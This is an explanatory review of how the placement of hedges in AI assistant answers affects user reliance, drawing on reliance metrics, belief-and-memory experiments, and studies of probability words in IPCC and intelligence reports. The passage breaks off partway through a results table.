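# Where an AI Answer Places Its Hedge and How That Shapes User Reliance

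## What a hedge is, where it can stand and how reliance is measured

A hedge is a word, phrase or mark that shows a particular claim may be wrong, or how likely it is to be right. "Probably", "I'm not sure, but" and "70% likely" are hedges. People use them often, and so do AI assistants built on large language models, the text-generating programs behind products like ChatGPT. These assistants can write just as fluently when they are wrong, so a hedge may be the only sign that a particular date or dosage needs checking.

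An assistant can put a hedge before the claim, inside the sentence that makes it, after it, or outside the answer's text, for example as a score in a side panel. Researchers study whether this placement changes how much people rely on an answer and whether they rely on it in the right cases. The evidence comes from psychology, risk communication, human-computer interaction and model training, fields that use different terms.

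### Hedges, disclaimers and refusals

The linguist George Lakoff argued in 1973 that everyday concepts have vague boundaries, and that hedges can make them fuzzier or less fuzzy. In 2010, Fraser treated hedging as a way for speakers to show how firmly they commit to a statement. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) applies both ideas to language models. A hedge can make a claim less precise without showing less commitment to it, and vice versa. "The library opened around 1931" is imprecise and would still be true if the library opened in 1932. "The library probably opened in 1931" gives an exact year but signals that it may be wrong. "Probably" is the kind of hedge that matters here, though a hurried reader may not distinguish it from "around".

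A disclaimer warns that the system can be wrong, in the same words whatever the claim. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested one that began "Remember to verify this information" and attached it to every answer in one group, right or wrong. It appeared in the text of the answer, as a hedge might, but it was a disclaimer because it never varied, so it could not help anyone tell a doubtful claim from a reliable one. A refusal withholds the claim. For example, "I can't say when the library opened" gives the reader no date to rely on.

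In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) coded uncertainty cues, disclaimers and refusals separately across 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message. Their definition of "disclaimer" is broader than the one used here and covers any condition or limitation on the response.

### One answer written five ways

Suppose someone asks an assistant about an imaginary library. The assistant has three claims to make: Ada Finch designed the building, it opened in 1931, and a flood closed it in 1968. The designer and the flood are close to certain. The opening date has about a 70% chance of being right, meaning that of many dates held with that confidence, roughly seven in ten would be correct.

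| Version | What the reader sees | What the reader could take it to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Opening hedge | "I'm not sure, but Ada Finch designed the library. It opened in 1931. A flood closed it in 1968." | The designer alone, or all three claims |
| Inline hedge | "Ada Finch designed the library. It probably opened in 1931. A flood closed it in 1968." | The opening date |
| Closing hedge | "Ada Finch designed the library. It opened in 1931. A flood closed it in 1968. I'm not certain about this." | The flood, the year of the flood, or everything |
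| Separate score | The three plain sentences, with "Confidence: 70%" in a box underneath | Each claim, or the answer as a whole |
| Standing disclaimer | The three plain sentences, with "AI can make mistakes" at the foot of the screen | Everything the assistant ever writes |

The opening version is awkward because, read narrowly, it casts doubt on the claim about the designer, which is certain, and makes the date look firm. The inline version marks the right claim, but it also invites the reader to treat the two unmarked claims as settled. That is harmless here, but it would do harm if the claim about the flood were also uncertain and the assistant had failed to mark it.

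The score "Confidence: 70%" is ambiguous despite its apparent precision, because the reader cannot tell whether it describes one claim or the whole answer. If the date has a 70% chance of being right, the designer and the flood each have a 98% chance, and the errors are independent, then the chance that all three claims are right is 0.7 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 67%, while the average chance per claim is about 89%. The score is therefore accurate for the date, nearly accurate for the whole answer and far too low for the designer.

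### Order, scope and channel

Talk of "placement" runs together several things that can vary independently.

Order is whether the hedge comes before or after the claim. A reader who sees the hedge first reads the claim with the doubt already in mind, while one who sees it afterward has already taken in the claim as a plain statement and has to revise that understanding.

Distance is how much text lies between the hedge and the claim, and scope is the set of claims that the reader takes the hedge to cover. Distance tends to make scope less clear, but a writer can fix this by naming the claim. "I'm not certain about the opening date", placed at the end, comes as late as the closing hedge in the table but is much clearer. A writer can also move an opening hedge next to its claim: "Ada Finch designed the library. I'm not sure, but it opened in 1931." The hedge has the same wording and still precedes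 its claim, but it now covers the opening date.

Readers find it hard to judge how much of an answer a doubt covers, even when no one has supplied a hedge. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 people long answers from a language model and asked them to highlight whatever seemed uncertain. Participants marked single words or details, sentences, whole passages and relations between claims. One asked, for example, how something already observed in 1054 could be "first detected" in 1968. Participants also hesitated over how much text to highlight. The sample was small, and the study recorded readers' own doubts rather than how they interpreted an assistant's hedge. Still, if people are unsure how far their own doubt extends, a vague "I'm not certain about this" does little to help them tell which claims it covers.

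A hedge's channel is whether it is part of the answer's text or separate from it. Someone who copies the library answer into an email copies "probably" but not the confidence box. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) studied hedges in the wording of answers partly because users might overlook information at the side of the screen or in introductory material.

Experiments seldom change just one feature of a hedge. Replacing "probably" in a sentence with a footnote that reads "70% likely" puts the hedge later, moves it further from the claim, takes it out of the running text and turns it from a word into a number. If readers then behave differently, the comparison alone cannot show which change was responsible.

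### Trust and reliance

Reliance means adopting the AI's answer or acting on it, whereas trust is an attitude. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) give the example of a bank client who does not trust an adviser but follows the advice because it is the best option available. Someone can also trust an adviser in general but reject one piece of advice. A questionnaire showing that hedges make an assistant seem more honest is therefore weak evidence of how readers use its answers.

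Overreliance is adopting an AI answer that is wrong, as when a reader prints the AI's date of 1931 in a leaflet but the library opened in 1934. Underreliance is rejecting an answer that is right and would have helped, as when 1931 is correct but a reader who remembered 1928 sticks with 1928. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when its answer helps and one's own judgement when it does not.

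Researchers define overreliance slightly differently. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, show that the definitions differ when a reader starts with a wrong answer, receives the same wrong answer from the AI and keeps it. An older method counts this as overreliance, while the scheme of Schemmer and colleagues leaves it out because the AI changed nothing. Overreliance rates from studies that use different definitions may therefore not be comparable.

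### From agreement to weight of advice

The simplest measure of reliance is agreement, the share of final answers that match the AI's. It suits a one-stage design, in which people see the question and the AI's answer together and respond once. Agreement overstates reliance, because some people would have given the same answer unaided. Kim and colleagues used it anyway because they assigned people to conditions at random, so a difference in agreement between conditions still reveals a difference in reliance. They also chose medical questions that they did not expect participants to be able to answer alone, so asking for a guess before showing the AI's answer would have told them almost nothing.

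In a two-stage design, people answer, see the AI's answer, and answer again, so the researcher can count how often they switch. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) defines the switch fraction as the number of decisions that people changed to match the system, divided by the number on which they first disagreed with it. According to Bo and colleagues, a first answer is also useful because paid online participants with no stake in a question may simply accept whatever they see, which inflates overreliance. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used two or more stages, but they included only studies that measured appropriate reliance, so the share in the wider field may well be lower. The design is less realistic than ordinary use. Many people ask an assistant for a date because they have no guess of their own, and a reader who has just committed to an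 answer may take a hedge as permission to keep it.

For numerical answers, two-stage studies can use weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a reader first guesses that the library opened in 1921, and the assistant answers 1931. If the reader settles on 1929, they have moved 8 of the 10 years toward the assistant's answer, so the weight is 0.8. If a hedge leads the same reader to settle on 1925, the weight is 0.4. A weight of 0 means the reader kept the first guess, and 1 means they adopted the assistant's answer.

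The formula is undefined when the first guess equals the advice, and it can give extreme values when the two are close. In an estimation task run by Bo and colleagues, one participant began at 600, received advice of 544 and finished at 4,480, for a weight of −69.3. The researchers excluded weights above 5 or below −5. The rate of reliance also depended on the threshold they chose. People relied on the AI in 79.7% of trials when any weight above 0.01 counted as reliance, but in 32.7% when only near-total adoption, a weight above 0.99, counted. The weight also doesn't show whether people were right to move toward the advice. If the library did open in 1921, the advice misled the reader whose weight was 0.8.

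All of these measures work better for an answer that makes one claim than for a paragraph. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people may accept one part of a model's output and reject another. A reader who accepts the name Ada Finch but looks up the date has used the inline hedge as intended, and a single accept-or-reject score for the whole answer cannot record that.

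### Two rates, and why lower reliance is not enough

To see whether people rely in the right cases, Schemmer and colleagues look only at disagreements in which one side is right, and compute a rate for each kind:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person kept the first answer.

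In their own experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Without explanations, participants took up correct advice in about 30% of the relevant cases and resisted incorrect advice in 72%. Highlighting the words behind the AI's verdict raised uptake of correct advice to 39%. Resistance to incorrect advice fell to 69%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. If highlighting had made people more willing to follow the AI in general, that resistance would have fallen further.

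In a hypothetical example of what this means for hedges, the AI and the reader disagree 200 times. The AI is right in 100 of these cases, and the reader is right in the other 100.

| | Followed helpful advice (of 100) | Kept own answer against harmful advice (of 100) | Right in the end (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedge | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Same hedge on every answer | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Hedge mostly on wrong answers | 76 | 70 | 146 |

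The hedge on every answer makes readers warier but no better at telling good answers from bad. They reject 20 more answers in each hundred, which lowers overreliance from 60 cases to 40 but raises underreliance from 20 to 40, so they are right exactly as often as before.

Accuracy can mislead too. If the percentages stay the same but the AI is wrong in 150 of the 200 disagreements, the blanket hedge raises the number of correct answers from 100 to 120. If the AI is right in 150, the number falls from 140 to 120. Bo and colleagues summarise the two rates as a ratio, dividing the rate of following helpful advice by the rate of following harmful advice. A ratio of 1 means that people follow good and bad advice equally often. In the table, the ratio rises from 1.33 (80/60) to 1.5 (60/40), which looks like an improvement, but the gap between the two rates stays at 20 percentage points. Reading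 both rates is safer than relying on any single summary of them.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, formally separate the two problems. They define reliance level as the probability that a person goes with the AI when the two disagree. They then imagine an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI as often as the person does but picks the best cases. Reliance loss is how much worse this constrained decision-maker does than an unconstrained ideal one, and it results from following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss is how much worse the person does than the constrained decision-maker, and it results from following the AI in the wrong cases.

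Without a hedge, the readers in the table follow the AI in 140 of 200 cases. A reader who always knew whether the AI was right, but still had to follow it in 140 cases, would get 160 right, so reliance loss is 40 answers. Discrimination loss is another 40. With the blanket hedge, readers follow the AI in 100 cases, which is the right number. Reliance loss falls to zero, but discrimination loss doubles to 80.

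Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, observed something close to this contrast. They showed 210 people recorded exchanges in which an AI followed instructions to place puzzle pieces, and asked whether they would accept each move. When the AI described the piece precisely without hedging, people accepted 79% of correct moves and 57% of wrong ones. For another group, the researchers, who knew the right answers, added a hedge after the description on about half of the wrong moves. This group accepted 74% of correct moves and 36% of wrong ones.

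Another group saw the same hedge wording in the same position, but it was attached to moves according to the model's own uncertainty estimate. They accepted 60% of correct moves and 50% of wrong ones. When the model needlessly hedged a correct move, acceptance was 49%, against 87% for the same moves without the hedge. Participants said what they would do rather than acting in a live task, so the exact percentages may not carry over. But the gap between accepting correct and wrong moves differed by 27 points between the two hedged groups, and only the choice of which moves to hedge could explain this, since the hedge's position was the same in both.

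## Qualifying a message before or after it: experiments on belief and memory

The puzzle experiment kept the hedge in one place and varied only which moves were hedged. Psychologists have also done the opposite, placing a warning before or after a message while keeping its content the same. Their warnings are blunter than a hedge: the word "false", a notice that half of a list is untrue, or a statement that a source is unreliable.

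Theories of belief differ on whether a warning should work best before, beside or after a claim, and Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021) lay out the case for each in *Timing matters when correcting fake news*. A warning read first might make people look harder at a headline's suspicious details, but it might also lead them to ignore the headline and never store it in memory as false. A warning beside the headline should make the two easier to connect, because people have both in mind at once. A warning read last can work as feedback, since someone who has just judged a headline true is surprised to see it marked "false", and surprise helps memory.

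If a hedge comes after a claim, the reader may have already accepted the claim. How serious this risk is depends partly on whether people can understand a statement without believing it.

### Understanding and believing

Descartes thought that a person first understands an idea, then judges it true or false. Spinoza thought that understanding an idea already involves accepting it, and that rejecting it takes a further step. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, restated the dispute as a question about memory. On Descartes's account, the mind attaches a "true" or "false" tag to each statement it has judged. On Spinoza's, it tags only the false ones and treats everything untagged as true.

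Both minds reach the same beliefs if nothing interrupts them. An interruption should make their beliefs differ, because a Spinozan mind stopped before the tagging step will keep treating a false statement as true, though it will still judge true statements correctly.

To test this, Gilbert and colleagues gave 35 students a list of statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor", supposedly translated from Hopi. The words were invented, so the students couldn't check the statements against what they knew. Each statement stayed on the screen for eight seconds. After a pause, the word "true" or "false" usually appeared. On some trials a tone sounded three-quarters of a second later, and the student had to press a button quickly. In a later test, the students correctly identified 55% of true statements and 55% of false ones when no tone had interrupted them. After an interruption, they identified 58%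 of the true statements but only 35% of the false ones, as Spinoza's account predicts.

The second experiment tested order directly. Women watched video clips of smiling men, and the word "true" or "false" appeared before or after each face to indicate whether the man's happiness was genuine. Interruption again reduced accuracy only for fake smiles, where correct identification fell from 65% to 35%. Knowing in advance that a smile was fake did not detectably reduce this effect.

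That result is only weak evidence that a distracted reader will believe a claim despite an opening hedge. The analysis covered only 18 women, and each saw just one interrupted face for each combination of label and order, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of order.

*You can't not believe everything you read* (1993) extended the argument to decisions. People read false information about a criminal defendant or a student, some under time pressure or while doing another mental task. Those who were rushed or distracted believed more of it and used it when they sentenced the defendant or said how much they liked the student.

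### Memory or guesswork?

The percentages in the Hopi experiment mix two things, remembering a label and guessing it. Suppose a person remembers the label on a share *m* of the statements and, when memory fails, guesses "true" with probability *g*. The expected scores are then:

correct on true statements = m + (1 − m) × g

correct on false statements = m + (1 − m) × (1 − g)

Someone who remembers 40% of the labels of each kind and guesses "true" 80% of the time when they don't remember will score 88% on true statements and 52% on false ones. If distraction halves their memory for both kinds of label, to 20%, the scores fall to 84% and 36%. Distraction harms both kinds of memory equally, but the score drops 4 points for true statements and 16 for false ones. A habit of guessing "true" can therefore produce something close to Gilbert's pattern even in a mind that tags truth and falsity in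 the same way.

Gilbert and colleagues had anticipated the objection. When students wrongly claimed to know about a statement they had never seen, they called it false more often than true (8% against 3%), which suggests they had no habit of guessing "true". The check isn't decisive, because someone who recognises a statement but has forgotten its label may guess differently from someone who doesn't recognise it.

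In *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, Nadarevic and Bell (2024) used a statistical model to estimate memory for the claim, memory for its label and guessing separately. They showed 208 people 60 advertising claims for fictitious brands, 48 of which had a badge marking them as true or false. One group saw 36 "true" badges and 12 "false" ones, and the other group saw the reverse. If the mind tags only falsehoods, people should remember "false" better than "true", but memory for the two labels did not differ reliably in either group. According to Nadarevic and Bell, most earlier experiments that accounted for guessing had the same result, and in one that Nadarevic ran with Erdfelder, undistracted people remembered "true" better.

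These results are strong evidence against the idea that people mark only false claims in memory. They are weaker evidence about the first moments of reading, because Nadarevic and Bell showed each badge together with its claim and did not interrupt the participants. It is reasonable to conclude that a reader who has time to take in a closing hedge can attach it to the claim, so the hedge does not necessarily come too late. If interrupted, the reader may remember the claim without the hedge, whichever theory of tagging is right.

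### How a message outlives the reason to doubt it

Even a warning that works at first may lose its effect. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, a paper on fake news warnings, describes how a message can regain its influence through the sleeper effect. Someone reads a persuasive message and is inclined to believe it, but then learns of a reason to discount it, such as a warning label, and believes it less. Over time, the person stops associating the reason with the message, so the message comes to mind without it and belief rises again.

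People are often said to forget the warning faster than the message, but they may not forget it entirely. A week later, a reader of the library answer might remember "1931" and also remember that the assistant was unsure about something, without connecting the two. *The Trajectory of Truth* discusses a related idea about why repeated statements seem truer, which is that people may remember a statement's content but forget where they encountered it.

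The effect of a warning should depend on whether it comes before or after the message. In *The continued influence effect and situation models*, some participants learned early how credible the sources were, and others learned late. The researchers expected timing to matter because people build a mental model of events as they read. Readers who know early that a source is unreliable could build the doubt into that model, while those who find out late would store the source's credibility as a separate memory with only a temporary link to the rest. Because both groups might show the same doubt in an immediate test, the researchers had everyone spend 45 minutes on other tasks first, to give the link time to decay.

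Brashier and colleagues found that verdicts on news headlines had more effect a week later when they came after the headline than when they came before it. The reasoning above would lead us to expect the opposite.

### "True" and "false" before, beside and after a headline

Across two nearly identical experiments, 2,683 people read 18 true and 18 false headlines from social media and rated the accuracy of each from 1 to 4. A control group saw no verdicts. The others saw a verdict of "true" or "false" for every headline, either on a separate screen just before it, on the same screen, or on a separate screen just after they had rated it. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again with no verdicts shown.

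Compared with no verdict, a verdict after the headline reduced misclassification by 25.3%, and one beside the headline reduced it by 8.6%. A verdict before the headline barely helped. Misclassification rose by 6.6% in the first experiment and fell by 5.7% in the second.

Those totals combine true and false headlines, which gave different results. On false headlines, a verdict beside the text and a verdict after it both lowered belief, and the difference between them could be due to chance (regression coefficients of −0.081 and −0.123, respectively). A verdict before the text did not reliably lower belief. On true headlines, a verdict after the text clearly worked better than one beside it. A hedge casts doubt on a claim rather than confirming it, so the false headlines are the closer comparison, and they give no firm reason to prefer placing a hedge after a claim over placing it beside the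 claim.

Brashier and colleagues think that people store both the misinformation and its correction, and that the correction then fades. In their view, the correction needs to be memorable, and feedback makes it so. Their procedure favored feedback, since participants rated each headline before they saw the verdict. The researchers acknowledge that people who scroll without judging what they read would have weaker first impressions to correct. Similarly, someone who asks an assistant when a library opened often has no opinion of their own for a hedge at the end of the answer to correct.

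They also suggest that people might remember "false" labels better if the labels were rarer and so more surprising. By the same reasoning, users might better remember the hedges of an assistant that hedges only now and then. But Nadarevic and Bell's results offer little support for this idea. When only 12 of the 48 badges said "false", people remembered those badges no better than the "true" ones.

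### A general warning before or after repeated claims

People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020), in *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True*, tested whether a warning reduces this effect. Their participants read 36 obscure trivia claims, half of them true, and later rated those claims mixed with 36 new ones. The warning stated that half of the claims were false but did not identify which.

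In the first experiment, 220 students gave their ratings three to six days after reading the claims. They accepted about 51% of the new claims whether or not they had seen a warning. Students with no warning accepted 70% of the repeated claims, while those who had read the warning before the claims accepted 60%, so the warning cut the effect of repetition roughly in half.

The second experiment added a late warning. It came after a 20-minute break, just before the final ratings.

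| Warning | New claims accepted | Repeated claims accepted | Effect of repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 78% | 31 points |
| Just before the ratings only | 46% | 80% | 34 points |
| Before the claims and again before the ratings | 53% | 65% | 12 points |

The late warning alone did not reduce the effect. In a third experiment, with 404 people, adding an early warning to the late one again more than halved the effect, and it made no difference whether people were told that "half" or "some" of the claims were false. According to Jalbert and colleagues, the late warning failed because people had already taken in the claims as true, and because being asked to rate truth is itself a hint that some claims are false.

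The early warning was less useful than these figures suggest. Across the three experiments, it made people more doubtful of everything they had read, including the half that was true, but did not improve their ability to tell true claims from false ones. It was closer to a blanket disclaimer than to a specific hedge such as "I'm not sure about the date".

### Why the best position differs between the experiments

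Brashier and colleagues found that verdicts were most useful after a message, while Jalbert and colleagues found that warnings were useful only before it. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because verdicts and warnings are different interventions.

| | Brashier and colleagues | Jalbert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the notice | A verdict on each headline | Some or half of the claims are false |
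| Task at first reading | Rate each headline's accuracy | Read only |
| Timing of the late notice | Immediately after each headline | About 20 minutes after the claims |
| Delay before final ratings | One week | 20 minutes, or three to six days |
| Main outcome | Telling true headlines from false ones | Extra belief in repeated claims |

Whether the notice is specific probably matters most. A person who reads 36 claims and then learns that half were false cannot tell which half. A general warning is useful only for prompting people to read more carefully, so it comes too late once they have finished reading. A specific verdict is still useful after the headline because it identifies which claim to doubt.

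"Late" also meant different things in the two studies. Brashier's participants saw the verdict while the headline was still fresh, whereas Jalbert's saw the warning after 20 minutes of unrelated questions. A hedge at the end of a long AI answer falls somewhere between the two, because it comes soon after the last claim but perhaps several minutes after the first. If it doesn't refer to a specific claim, it also has the weaknesses of Jalbert's late warning.

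Jalbert and Brashier measured different outcomes, so their conclusions would have differed even if everything else had matched. Jalbert's early warning succeeds if the aim is to weaken the effect of repetition but fails if the aim is to separate truth from falsehood. The length of the delay explains less of the difference and can't account for it alone, since Jalbert's early warning still worked after several days while Brashier's early verdict did not work after a week.

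Brashier's design provides limited evidence about hedges because the early and late verdicts appeared on separate screens from the headline. A reader who saw "false" first had to remember it until the headline appeared. A reader of "I'm not sure, but it opened in 1931" doesn't have to do this, because the doubt and the date share a sentence. In that respect, an opening hedge, or a closing hedge that directly follows its claim, is closer to a verdict shown beside the headline than to one shown on its own screen.

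### "I think" at the start, in the middle and at the end

Philosophers and linguists have examined much smaller movements. Urmson (1952), in *Parenthetical verbs*, discussed verbs such as "suppose", "believe" and "guess", which a speaker can put in three places:

- I think the library opened in 1931.
- The library opened, I think, in 1931.
- The library opened in 1931, I think.

Speranza (2012) reproduces Urmson's argument with changes and added comments. On this account, whether "I think" comes at the start, middle, or end of a sentence is often a matter of style. The phrase signals how far the hearer should rely on the rest of the sentence, much as "probably" does. Unlike "I am miserable", which describes a feeling, it doesn't describe an event in the speaker's mind. Verbs used this way form a rough scale, from "know" through "believe" and "suspect" down to "guess".

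The position of a hedge sometimes changes the meaning. If one person says "I think it opened in 1928" and another replies "Well, I think it opened in 1931", the second speaker is contrasting two opinions, and "I think" is part of the point. Koev describes a related difference with reported speech in *Parentheticality, assertion strength, and discourse*. Someone who says "The archivist said that the library opened in 1931" commits to a fact about the archivist. Someone who says "The library opened, the archivist said, in 1931" puts forward the date itself, and the inserted phrase adjusts how strongly. An assistant that moves "one source says" from the start of a sentence to the middle may therefore assert more than before.

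When the three versions of "I think" mean the same thing, they are unusually well suited to an experiment on placement. The wording is identical and the hedge moves by only a few words, so a difference in reliance would point to the order of reading. This no longer holds when a sentence makes two claims, because it is then unclear whether a final "I think" covers one or both, as with any other closing hedge.

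### Hedged wording and persuasion

Persuasion researchers have mostly varied which hedge a speaker uses. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online magazine, reports on seven studies that compared hedges by how high a likelihood they imply ("likely" implies a higher one than "might") and by whether they are personal ("in my opinion") or general ("probably"). Hedges that implied a higher likelihood persuaded people more, and so did personal ones, because both made the speaker seem more confident.

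The finding about personal hedges complicates any comparison of positions, because an opening hedge usually contains "I", as in "I'm not sure, but" or "I think", while an inline hedge is often an impersonal "probably". "I think it opened in 1931" and "It probably opened in 1931" therefore differ in perspective as well as position. If people rely more on the first sentence, the "I" may be the reason. Making an answer more persuasive doesn't make it more accurate, so a hedge that makes a wrong date more convincing is harmful.

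*Hedges and Readers* added hedges to the first half, the second half or both halves of textbook passages on science and social studies. It also varied whether the hedges were personal and how intense they were. In general, the students who learned most had read hedged versions. Learning improved most with personal, low-intensity hedges in the second half, while the science passage improved attitudes most when it had personal, high-intensity hedges throughout.

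This is not good evidence for putting hedges late. Three locations, two voices and two intensities make twelve versions of each passage, and the best of twelve can look impressive partly by luck. Moving the hedges to the second half also meant hedging different statements, so any effect could come from the hedges' position or from the statements they qualified. Learning and attitudes are also different outcomes from belief in the particular claim hedged.

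### From "false" to "perhaps"

The predicted effect of a hedge on a single claim depends on when the reader will use the answer. Someone who acts within seconds has little time to forget the hedge, so the sleeper effect hardly matters. The hedge's effect then depends on whether the reader sees it and connects it to the right claim. Readers who stop once they have the date will miss a closing hedge. They will read an opening hedge, but one as vague as "some of this may be wrong" is likely to make them doubt the whole answer, as Jalbert's early warning did.

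Someone who uses the date a week later needs to remember that it was uncertain. The headline results favour a specific hedge in the same sentence as the claim, or straight after it, over a notice well before it. The reasoning behind the sleeper effect favours doubt that the reader can take into account from the start. A hedge inside the sentence fits both findings, which is a good reason to expect its effect to last, though none of these experiments tested one.

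All of this draws on research on falsehood. Readers should drop a claim they are told is false, so researchers can count any fall in belief as a success. A hedge such as "perhaps" should instead lead readers to believe the claim somewhat less. In Urmson's account, a speaker who says "I suppose" still puts the statement forward as true, but with less assurance.

The 1931 date, which has a 70% chance of being right, shows how much this matters. A common way to score a belief is to square the difference between the probability a person assigns to a claim and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better.

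| The reader's belief in the date | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0%: treats the hedge as "false" | 0.7 × 1² + 0.3 × 0² = 0.70 |
| 100%: ignores the hedge | 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30 |
| 70%: takes the hedge as intended | 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 |

A user who reads "probably" as "false" makes a much worse mistake here than one who doesn't notice the word. The position that lowers belief the most is ideal for correcting fake news, but it would be the wrong place for this hedge.

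Readers may also find it harder to learn from "perhaps" than from "false". Feedback given after a claim should be more memorable when it contradicts what the reader believed, as "false" does for someone who thought the claim was true. "Perhaps" expresses only mild doubt, so it doesn't create that contradiction. Research on repeated statements offers little help, because most of it attached no label to the statements. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* sorted its results by the label people saw when they first met a statement. It included 33 effect sizes for "true", 40 for "false" and 287 for no label, and had no category for "uncertain".

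## Probability words with the number beside them or in a table

Climate scientists and intelligence analysts often have to use words like "perhaps". To limit misunderstanding, their organisations give each probability word an official range of percentages, so researchers can check whether readers interpret the word as its author meant it. Several experiments have compared putting the range in brackets beside the word with putting it in a separate table. These are the controlled experiments that come closest to comparing an inline hedge with a separate note.

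### Two official scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, uses a seven-step scale of probability words. US intelligence agencies also use a seven-step scale, set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies.

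| IPCC term | Range | Directive 203 term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally unlikely | under 1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| More likely than not | over 50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | over 66% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | over 90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Virtually certain | over 99% | Almost certain | 95–99% |

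An event with an 85% chance is "very likely" in an intelligence report but only "likely" in a climate report. The IPCC's ranges also overlap. "Likely" covers 66% to 100%, so it correctly describes an event with a 95% chance, even though "very likely" would be more informative. Budescu, Por and Broomell (2012), in *Effective communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, suspected that most people would find this confusing, but they had no data on this.

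The IPCC and the National Intelligence Council both give the numerical ranges for their probability words separately from the sentences that use them, so a reader who sees "unlikely" has to remember its range or look it up. The IPCC includes its table in every report (Budescu, 2016, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*). The National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for senior US officials, explains its terms in a text box called "What We Mean When We Say" (National Intelligence University, 2024).

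### What readers of climate reports understood

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, gave people sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probability each hedge conveyed. One group saw only the sentences, another could also consult the translation table, and a third saw the probability range next to the hedge in each sentence. Answers were well outside the official ranges even when people had the table, and were closest to them when the range was in the sentence.

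The same three researchers then ran a national survey in the United States, published in 2012 and summarised in *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019). People's best estimates fell within the official range 21% of the time with no guidance, 19% with the table and 30% with the range in the sentence, so access to the table made no useful difference. The average estimate was 44% for "unlikely" and 54% for "likely", a gap of 10 points, compared with at least 33 on the IPCC's scale.

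A study published in 2014 extended the comparison to 25 samples in 24 countries, with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. It had no group without guidance. Half the design gave people the sentences with access to the table, and the other half put the range in the sentence. In every sample, readers' estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC's authors intended. Budescu gives the share of estimates that agreed with the official range:

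| Term | Table available | Range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |

Average agreement rose from 27% to 40%, and most of that gain came from the two "very" terms. Bracketed ranges also made the words' meanings more similar across languages. The table had so little effect partly because people clicked the link to it only about one time in eight.

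Even with the range in front of them, most people gave an estimate outside it. More than half of those who read "very likely (greater than 90%)" answered 90% or less. Some may have been giving their own opinion about the climate instead of interpreting what the authors meant. In the US survey, interpretations varied with people's ideology and views on climate change, although the bracketed range helped whatever those views were.

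Budescu also blames the IPCC's scale, because most people don't reserve "very likely" for chances above 90%. He and other researchers used Americans' everyday understanding of the four terms to set new ranges, then rescored the answers that British and Australian participants had already given. Agreement was about 40% with the new ranges and 26% with the IPCC's. That gain is as large as the one from moving the range into the sentence, and it required no change to what anyone read. It is partly due to the wider range for "very likely", which is easier to hit. Still, the result means that a poor choice of word can cause as much misunderstanding as poor placement of the number.

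### Four ways to show the same range

Wintle and colleagues tested the intelligence scale, whose ranges don't overlap in the IPCC's way. They recruited 924 people, about half of them in Australia, and showed each person eight statements from US intelligence reports containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". Everyone saw the same statements in one of four formats:

- no range at all;
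- a link that opened the full table in a new window;
- a tooltip, which displayed the range when the reader moved the mouse over the word;
- the range in brackets straight after the word.

For each statement, people gave the lowest, best and highest probability that they thought the authors had in mind. The researchers scored the match between a reader's range and the official one like this:

overlap = length the two ranges share / length from the lowest end of either to the highest end of either

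If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 percentage points. Together they span 19, so the overlap is 53%.

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, objected that this score penalises precision. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 60–75% has understood it, since that falls within the official range of 55–80%, but scores only 15/25, or 60%. They reanalysed the data with a score that divides the length of the overlap by the length of the reader's range. The reader who answered 60–75% now scores 100%, and the one who answered 1–15% scores 10/14, or 71%.

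Mandel and Irwin also treated flawed answers more cautiously. If someone's lowest figure was above their highest, Wintle and colleagues had reordered the figures, but Mandel and Irwin dropped the answer. If someone had left the lowest figure for an "unlikely" term blank, Wintle and colleagues had assumed it was zero, while Mandel and Irwin left it blank.

| Format | Overlap, Wintle and colleagues | Overlap, Mandel and Irwin | Best estimate within official range, Wintle and colleagues |
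|---|---|---|---|
| No range | 32% | 51% | 59% |
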